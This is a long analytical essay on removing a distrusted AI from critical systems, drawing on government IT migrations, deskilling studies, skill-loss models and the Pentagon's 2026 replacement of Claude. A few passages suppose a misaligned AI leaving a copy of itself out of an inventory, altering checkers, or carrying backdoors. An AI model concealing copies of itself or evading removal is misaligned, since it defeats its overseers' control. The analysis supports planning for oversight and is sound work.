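Keeping such systems is expensive. The ten on the 2019 list together cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). The IRS's file of business taxpayers, which joined the list in 2025, costs $332 million a year by itself. The IRS first estimated that modernising it would cost $549 million, and an independent assessment put the figure at $1.25 billion, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. Even the higher figure is less than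 four years of running costs, though the new system would also cost money to run.

Money is therefore only part of the difficulty. More than 60,000 IRS employees use another of the old systems every day to work on taxpayers' cases, and the agency's 2027 plan still lists a roadmap for modernising it as a future objective. In 2009 the IRS abandoned one attempt to replace its file of individual taxpayers, and it does not expect to complete the successor project until 2030. Kevin Walsh of GAO warned that agencies without a plan to turn off an old system may end up maintaining both it and its replacement.

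These cases probably overstate the time a determined victor would need, because the agencies could put the work off every year and, Walsh says, often lacked money and expertise. But military departments have also struggled. GAO reviewed 24 business computing programmes at the Defense Department, some of them for logistics, and found several running a year or more late. And an old tax program is in one respect easier to replace than an AI model, because a programmer who knows the language can read what it does line by line.

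### Removing the AI from one supply office

Suppose the victor decides to replace the AI with a simpler system that it trusts, which plans once a day.

The office starts with an inventory of every place where the AI runs or someone uses it. Official lists miss things. GAO found, for example, that the IRS had left several tools for building criminal cases out of its AI inventory. The office then makes a dependency map, which records who relies on each use. This can be difficult even for a well-documented project. In *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), TIGTA, the inspector general's office that oversees the IRS, reported that it could not determine which other projects were waiting for a new tax-processing program because the IRS's plan did not name them.

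The office should also freeze new uses of the AI on the first day, or the inventory will be out of date before anyone finishes it.

Engineers can then adapt the new system and submit it for accreditation while depot clerks convert their data. At the same time, builders can add fuel tanks at the hospitals, because deliveries will adjust to shortages more slowly.

Once the new system is ready, the office runs it in parallel with the old one and compares the results. The IRS did this with its new tax program, a Java conversion of two old assembly-language programs. The agency began the project in 2016 and required the new output to match the old. The team was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before an eight-month parallel run. It could not do so in time, so the agency's chief information officer let the run begin while the team was still fixing defects. Under that schedule,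 the program would not have handled a peak tax season until after it went live in January 2025. The IRS then postponed the launch (Government Executive, 2024), although it had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

Comparing the old and new systems is harder for the supply office than it was for the IRS. The IRS could mostly treat the old program's answers as correct, but two good supply plans can assign every lorry differently, and a new system that matched the old AI's plans would repeat any mistakes in them. The lorries can also follow only one plan, so nobody can see how the other would have turned out. The office would have to give the new system a few depots at a time and watch whether they run short.

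At cut-over, the new system replaces the old one everywhere. Engineers normally keep the old system ready in case the new one fails, as the IRS planned to do. Here the old system is an AI the victor distrusts, so the victor must decide whether it can accept that AI as the fallback. If it can't, it needs another fallback, such as several weeks of extra stock at each depot.

Finally, the office checks for remnants, including surviving copies of the AI, forgotten programs and passwords that still work. Sculley and colleagues recount that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code. The first wartime version of the AI still runs the pumps at the fuel port, and if the inventory missed it, this check is the last chance to find it.

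With invented but plausible durations, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Must wait for | Weeks needed | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nothing | 4 | Week 4 |
| Dependency map | Inventory | 6 | Week 10 |
| Freeze on new uses | Nothing | 1 | Week 1 |
| Adapting the new system | Dependency map | 8 | Week 18 |
| Accreditation | Adapted system | 12 | Week 30 |
| Converting depot data | Dependency map | 10 | Week 20 |
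| Building hospital tanks | Dependency map | 30 | Week 40 |
| Parallel running | Accreditation and converted data | 12 | Week 42 |
| Cut-over | Parallel running and hospital tanks | 1 | Week 43 |
| Check for remnants | Cut-over | 4 | Week 47 |

The steps add up to 88 weeks of work, but the removal takes 47 because some of them overlap. The total is set by the longest chain of dependent steps, which runs from the inventory through the map, adaptation, accreditation and parallel running to the cut-over and final check. Doubling the number of clerks who convert data would save no time, since they already finish ten weeks before accreditation does. Cutting accreditation from 12 weeks to 4 would save only 2 weeks, because everyone would then be waiting for the hospital tanks.

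The schedule also depends on the right people being available. According to MeriTalk (2026), the IRS lost experienced staff who bought its computer systems, which delayed updates and slowed the processing of paper tax returns in 2026.

### Whether AI can make the removal cheap

AI can already do much of the software work in that schedule. Programmers credited an AI coding assistant as co-author in 43% of the changes that Kim matched to a retired model. If AI can translate old code and convert data at little cost, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts, the record of government systems may be a poor guide to the future.

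AI can also help to show that new code is correct. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

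The victor could use a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that engineers have verified, will reject any invalid proof. The victor could therefore order the old AI to write an ordinary planning program, with fixed rules that people can read, and to prove that the program never sends a depot more fuel than its tanks can hold. The victor would need a checker that the old AI had no chance to alter.

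Someone still has to choose which properties of the planning program to prove. A program that never crashes or overfills a tank may still leave hospitals short in a bad winter, and nobody can fully specify good judgement. If the victor swapped in a new AI model instead, proofs about the planning program would not show what that model's aims are.

The old AI would be most dangerous in jobs where an omission leaves nothing to check. A checker can reject a false proof, and running the old and new systems side by side may expose a bad translation. But if the AI draws up the inventory and leaves out one copy of itself, no test will fail. People should do the inventory, the map and the search for remnants, perhaps with a weaker AI that the victor trusts, even though this will take longer.

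If a trustworthy AI migrator cut the inventory, the map, the adaptation and the data conversion to one week each, it would take 24 weeks of work out of the schedule. The victor would still wait 37 weeks for the removal, because the builders would need just as long to finish the hospital tanks.

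## How people and organisations lose a skill, and how long it takes to regain it

If the victor wants people to plan its supplies again, the removal schedule must also include time to find or train planners, which could easily take longer than any other step.

An organisation can lose a skill even if nobody who had it has forgotten it. Its experts retire or change jobs, taking with them whatever they never wrote down, and it stops running the training course. In the supply office, the six remaining planners are out of practice, some of the 34 who went to the front have died, and no recruit has learned the work from any of these planners.

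### Experienced people who stop practising

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who regularly used such software, performed without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the share was 22.4% in examinations they did unaided, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. That is a fall of about a fifth, measured over 1,443 examinations.

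The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. As the review notes, the season or the mix of patients could also have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. They may have been used to seeing marks on the screen and looked less carefully without them, which a few days of practice might fix.

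Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same loss of skill in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors each did colonoscopies without AI software, then with it, then without it again, 5,013 in all. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill by the end.

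This trial was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final run. The two studies' results are also closer than they look, because a drop of about 15% in the odds of detection would fit both. In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma (confidence interval 11% to 47% lower). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI period (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher).

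Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different automatic systems switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls fairly well, although only two of them ever practised without the main automatic aids.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where the plane was and what had to happen next. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. When the experimenters secretly made the altimeter lag, 12 pilots followed it and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

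Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. But they cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft.

Supply planning is almost entirely keeping track of things and working out what comes next, so it is probably one of the skills people lose more quickly. Approving the AI's plans may do little to preserve it. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep more of their skill. They also doubt that people can concentrate for long on a system that seldom fails.

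### Recruits who learn with AI

Most of the people the victor trains will never have planned by hand, and wartime recruits will have learned with the AI's help. Several experiments have tested what people learn when an AI helps them.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in late 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

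Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. They did not realise that they had learned less. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, in a study for Anthropic's fellows programme. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone needs to check an AI's work.

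Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Groups that relied on it to write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%, while groups that asked it to explain ideas, or the code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven members, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The experiment covered only one library and about an hour of work.

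In another study, *Borrowed or kept?*, experimenters told some participants to adopt an AI's text. Twenty minutes later, working without the AI, these participants reasoned worse than people who had never used it. Participants who had to settle their own position before consulting the AI showed no such loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) links weaker progress on logic puzzles to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning.

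*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI in a user's practice record were associated with slower progress, except among users who belonged to teams at two elite contests. Those contests forbid AI, so they may select for people who use it to increase their practice rather than reduce it.

AI can also leave trainees better at working alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds while software showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. The trainees still made every stitch themselves, and they later outperformed a control group without the guidance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and found that those who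 had trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards.

The supply office could have used the AI in a similar way, by having each recruit draft one depot's plan before seeing the AI's version. This would take perhaps an hour a day from people with other urgent work, so an office at war would be tempted to drop it.

These experiments lasted between an hour and a few months. None followed people through years of delegation or measured how long they took to regain a lost skill.

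### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict the long-run effect with a mathematical model. They conclude that skill can collapse once AI becomes capable enough, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The left side is the speed at which skill changes. On the right:

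- H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full mastery.
- D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. They learn only from the rest, which is 1 − D.
- α is the learning rate.
- H + ε makes learning faster for people who already know something. The small number ε, which the paper sets at 0.01, allows for some learning from nothing, through education or training.
- 1 − H slows learning as people approach mastery.
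- βHD is forgetting, where β is the forgetting rate. People forget faster when they delegate more, and those with more skill have more to lose.

Suppose a planner starts with a skill of 0.8, and α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, as in the paper's simulations. If the planner delegates half the work, learning adds about 0.004 per time step and forgetting removes 0.012, so skill falls and eventually settles at about 0.41. If the planner delegates only a fifth, learning initially adds more than forgetting removes, and skill rises until it settles at about 0.85.

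In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when their colleagues delegate more. Delegating makes people less skilled, which widens the gap between their ability and the AI's and gives them more reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different values of K, which they estimate by dividing an AI's score on professional tests by an expert's. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply. They estimate K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, so by this measure AI had passed the threshold by March 2023. But the time steps have no fixed length, so the simulation can't be used to work out when the collapse in skill should have become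 visible.

The threshold also depends on how the simulation works. The equations have no sharp change at 0.85, and the fully skilled state stays stable in them until K reaches 1. The collapse comes earlier in the simulation because random fluctuations push individuals into dependence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis from the model and that nobody has yet observed it.

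### Why the calibration is weak

Park and colleagues took one figure for skill loss in each of four fields and, for each field, chose the forgetting rate that reproduced it. Any curve with one adjustable rate can pass through one point, so the match is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. They concede this, but argue that it is useful to see one structure fit several fields.

Some of the figures do not measure a loss over time. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues compared pupils who used the chatbot with pupils who did not, averaged the results of all four exams, and found a 17% gap. For education, the model treats this gap as a decline over four sessions, but the chatbot users may have learned less than the others without losing anything they already knew.

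For aviation, the model assumes that pilots lost 38% of their skill over 20 years. Park and colleagues attribute the figure to a related paper by Casner and Schooler, but it matches the share of pilots who missed one heading in the simulator, six of 16. That share would represent a 38% loss of skill only if nearly all 16 would once have passed that test, which nobody checked.

The model fits the Polish colonoscopy result with a forgetting rate of 2% a week. If that rate continued, doctors would lose almost two-thirds of their skill within a year. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after using the software for several months.

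The largest study uses school mathematics scores from the international PISA survey in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses internet use as a proxy for delegation, although pupils who have the internet do not necessarily use it to do their mathematics. Pupils sat the last of these tests before ChatGPT existed. Each round also tested different pupils, so the scores cannot show whether individual pupils forgot what they had learned.

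The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in these scores, but countries differ much more from one another than from their own past results, so a forecast that every country would repeat its 2003 score would probably also do well. Park and colleagues accept that school reforms, the pandemic and other changes may have contributed to the decline, and that their analysis does not establish a cause.

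Recovery depends mainly on the learning rate α, which has even less support. The paper sets α to 1 when it estimates forgetting, uses 0.05 in the simulations and gets 0.013 from the school scores.

### How long recovery takes in the model

The claim that recovery is nearly impossible does not follow from the equation. If people take back all the work, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears, and

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

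Solving this gives the time needed to go from a starting skill H₀ to a target H₁:

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) ÷ ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] ÷ (α(1 + ε)).

With ε = 0.01, regaining a skill level of 0.8 takes about 1.4/α from a start of 0.5 and 5.9/α from zero. Park and colleagues suggest a much longer timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. In their appendix, they say that getting from zero to 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units when α is 0.05, but the equation gives 92. In their own sensitivity test, they report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε.

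The estimate of 100/α is too long because it applies the learning speed at zero skill to the whole recovery. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill grows, and someone at a skill level of 0.1 already learns about ten times as fast as someone at zero. Getting from zero to 0.1 takes more than 40% of the time needed to get from zero to 0.8.

A person with no skill is a beginner, and beginners take years to learn a trade. If a new recruit takes three years to become a good planner, α is about 2 a year. By the same equation, a planner whose skill has fallen to 0.5 would recover to 0.8 in about eight months. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn material faster than they first learned it, which is consistent with a shorter recovery for veterans.

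The value of ε matters most to people who start from nothing:

| Starting skill | Time to reach 0.8 if ε = 0.1 | If ε = 0.01 | If ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2/α | 1.4/α | 1.4/α |
| 0.25 | 2.1/α | 2.4/α | 2.5/α |
| 0 | 3.5/α | 5.9/α | 8.3/α |

Even if ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001, recovery from zero takes less than two and a half times as long, but if ε is exactly zero, it never begins. Park and colleagues link ε to training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, so an organisation that has lost all of these most resembles the case they warn about. Losing the teachers would probably also lower α, and halving α doubles all the times in the table.

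These figures assume that people take back all the work. If the victor returns only half, the planner in the earlier example never gets beyond 0.41, however long the victor waits. If a cautious handover leaves the AI with much of the planning, people might therefore never become able to take over the rest.

### Organisations that had to rebuild a skill

Some of what an organisation knows is not written down. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers. Their computer models were elaborate but still simplified the physics, so the designers needed judgement to know when to trust a result. They had acquired it by seeing their designs tested, and newcomers learned it by working beside experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and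 testing stopped for long enough, this knowledge would be lost when the people who held it died. A later generation would have to reinvent part of the work, and in that sense nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

They supported this with the history of other countries' atomic bomb programmes. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain still took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and needed four years after the war. Both countries also had to build plants to make plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the time they took.

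The United States later lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by the US Navy's submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. The government needed more when it began a programme to refurbish the warheads in 2000. GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

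The agency built a new plant, but the material did not come out right. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained in 2009 that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone who asked. Pre-war supply planning may have relied on similar accidents, such as a depot clerk who always kept a few tonnes of fuel off the books.

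Britain also lost some of its ability to design and build submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had about 13,000 workers while it was building missile submarines around 1990, and roughly 3,000 a decade later. When the government ordered three new Astute-class attack submarines from the yard's owner in 1997, many experienced designers had left, and the Ministry of Defence had cut the staff who could have supervised the design closely. The programme ran late. A 2011 study by the research organisation RAND attributed the delays partly to these losses and partly to other causes, including a new computer design system. From 2003 the American submarine builder Electric Boat sent people to help. Britain could recover more quickly because the United States had kept building submarines and was willing to share its expertise.

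The US Navy had a much easier time regaining celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy dropped its course in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, and the Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. Worried about attacks on satellite signals, the Navy began teaching ship navigators again in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015. The method was still in textbooks, almanacs still listed the positions of the stars, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. But the Academy's new lessons lasted only about three hours, enough to understand the method but not to become good at it. Pentagon staff who went back to spreadsheets after losing Claude in 2026 had been away from them for a far shorter time.

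Canada's government cut experienced payroll staff before it knew whether their replacement worked. Its Phoenix payroll system, which went live in 2016, was meant to pay nearly 300,000 public servants under about 80,000 pay rules. Before the launch, 46 departments cut about 1,200 pay adviser jobs, and a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, took over the work with about 550 staff, many of them new to the job. The centre was falling behind before Phoenix started, and after the launch tens of thousands of people were paid too much, too little or nothing.

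The auditor general also blamed managers who had cancelled a pilot test and removed important functions from the software, but the staff cuts left few people who could correct the errors by hand. The government had to open temporary pay offices and more than double the number of pay staff.

The table shows how long each recovery took. The Fogbank cost comes from GAO, the Astute cost from a House of Commons committee in 2009, and the Phoenix cost from Canada's parliamentary budget officer in 2019.

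| Skill | What remained | Time to regain it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making Fogbank | A few records and hardly any experienced staff | About 8 years from the start of the programme to the first refurbished warhead | $69 million over budget |
| Building attack submarines | The shipyard, some engineers and American help | 13 years from order to service, nearly 5 of them delay | £1.35 billion over budget for three boats |
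| Celestial navigation | Textbooks, almanacs and teachers elsewhere | 5 years without training, then a few hours of lessons | Small |
| Paying Canada's public servants | Some pay advisers and a faulty system | Still clearing errors 9 years later | About C$2.6 billion to stabilise and replace the system |

Each of these programmes had other troubles, so none of the cases isolates the effect of lost skill. Nor do they suggest that an organisation needs centuries to recover. The Navy restored its celestial navigation course easily because other people had preserved the skill in a form it could copy. Remaking Fogbank took years, even though the government had money, a surviving product to examine and strong reasons to hurry.

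### Training planners from the few who remain

The supply office's recovery depends heavily on how many of the 34 planners at the front are alive and can still build a plan. Suppose each of them can train three recruits a year, and each recruit can teach after that year. If the army recalls ten planners, the office has 40 after one year. If it can recall only two, the office has 8 after one year, 32 after two, and more than 40 after three.

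The teachers would need real depots to practise on, so the office would have to take some work back from the AI from the beginning. They would also be teaching the weekly plan they remember, but the army is now used to a new plan every ten minutes. Recalling them becomes less useful every year as they forget, leave the army or die. If none of them can be found, the office has to start from the pre-war manuals, and nobody will be able to tell which pages are wrong.

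## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, the eve of a war with Iran, the US government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's model Claude within six months. American forces kept using Claude against Iran while they replaced it, and the removal took a little over seven months. The US military is the only one known to have removed an AI system during a war. A military with enough trained planners could return the work to humans, but the US military did something easier and replaced Claude with other AI systems.

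### What Claude did

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon signed up Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI at about the same time, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

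The Pentagon nominally had four suppliers, but still only one on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" partly because Anthropic's rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

Claude's most important use was in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. In the Iran campaign, Maven helped find and rank targets in real time, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee. Claude's main task was to read and summarise many intelligence reports and pick out patterns faster than a human analyst could, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery,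 a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that once took days of analysis. He was describing AI in the campaign generally, and nobody has published Claude's share of that work.

Claude had much less independence than the AI in the faction's supply office. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It was added on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. But some developers had built agents to search large amounts of data, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Even so, if Claude had suddenly stopped working, analysts would have read more slowly, but convoys would not have had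 to wait for route numbers.

The Pentagon also had the authority and the technical means to remove Claude at any time, like the victor in the scenario. After Anthropic handed over each model, the Pentagon and its contractors tested it and ran it on systems that Anthropic could not access.

### A dispute about the supplier

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a portal that offers AI tools to military staff. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

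The Pentagon held that a company should not restrict lawful uses of a critical tool, because that would put the company in the chain of command, according to a statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that officials also argued that the two categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier.

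The quarrel worsened because of a January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials said that Anthropic had afterwards asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Michael said on a podcast that he had begun to wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in the next fight. Claude had been in use for more than a year by the time he took this worry to Hegseth. He described "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when it realized how much it depended on one supplier.

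Nobody in the government alleged that Claude was misaligned. Michael came closest in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive systems. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

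The government later retreated from much of this. It offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It still argued that it could not rely on the company to supply a trustworthy model next time. The Pentagon audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious code, and the government did not claim to have found any.

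In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Defense Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

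### Three deadlines

On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months. Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude straight away, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The court's order doesn't describe what either agency had used Claude for, so they may have acted quickly because they had built little around it, or because they were willing to put up with the disruption.

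The Pentagon's own deadline moved twice.

| Instruction | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post on 27 February | 6 months | 27 August |
| Memo of 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Memo of 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed both memos. In the first, she reserved the right to exempt "mission-critical activities" for which "no viable alternative exists", if the unit sent her a plan for reducing the risk. She also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Alper in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

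These two instructions conflict. An office that relied on Claude for missile defence would be a top priority for removal but would also have one of the best cases for an exemption. A victor would have the same difficulty with the fuel port or the electricity grid, where both a misaligned AI and its sudden removal could do the most damage.

The April memo restarted the 180 days. It was almost identical to the first, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. The wording may have changed because the California court had temporarily blocked the designation a week earlier, while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The Pentagon did not respond to Breaking Defense's questions.

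The order then took months to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. When the notice went out, 98 of the 180 days had passed, although the laboratory had apparently warned some contractors earlier.

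Replacements were available from the start. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced an agreement to work on classified networks, and the Pentagon soon brought in xAI. But in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Generals and regional commanders also began calling small AI companies that had struggled to get their attention (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

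### When Claude actually stopped

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He gave the figure as a spoken estimate and did not say what he was counting. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, took him to mean 90% of the classified AI workload. A workload could mean a computer system, a contract or a share of user requests. If 90% of requests had moved, far more than a tenth of the systems might still have been waiting to move.

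The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the South Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The BBC's report came 220 days after the original order, 39 days after the first deadline and 6 days after the last. Several sources told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same story.

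The BBC's sources and the Pentagon could both be right about the final date, since use could have ended within those few days. Michael's September account that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" is harder to reconcile with the sources, because Maven was the best-known route by which Claude supported the Iran campaign. Perhaps Claude remained in other intelligence tools, or perhaps parts of Maven moved later than Michael believed. In a department that large, the person in charge of a removal may not know everywhere the system still runs.

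If Michael's 90% is roughly right, the last tenth of the removal went only slightly slower than the average pace before it. The Pentagon took 195 days to reach 90%, and at that pace the rest would have taken about 22 more days; it took about 25. This is weak evidence, because the 90% was a spoken guess and the Pentagon hardly started moving work until April. But it gives no sign of the long tail of forgotten uses that one would expect from the history of old government systems. If such uses exist, the Pentagon may not have found them yet.

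### What the changeover cost the people doing the work

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that technicians could easily replace one model with another. The harder part was replacing what users and contractors had built around Claude. Maven contained many prompts and workflows, or series of automated tasks, that programmers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir had to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers who had made their own agents to search data expected to lose them.

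An official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to query large data sets were in some cases doing it by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. This is the only return to human work described in public accounts of the removal, and nobody has reported how long it lasted or how much slower the work was.

Contractors first had to find where they were using Claude, which could be difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A firm might use a program without knowing that it sent requests to Anthropic's model. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specialises in government contracts, said companies would also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

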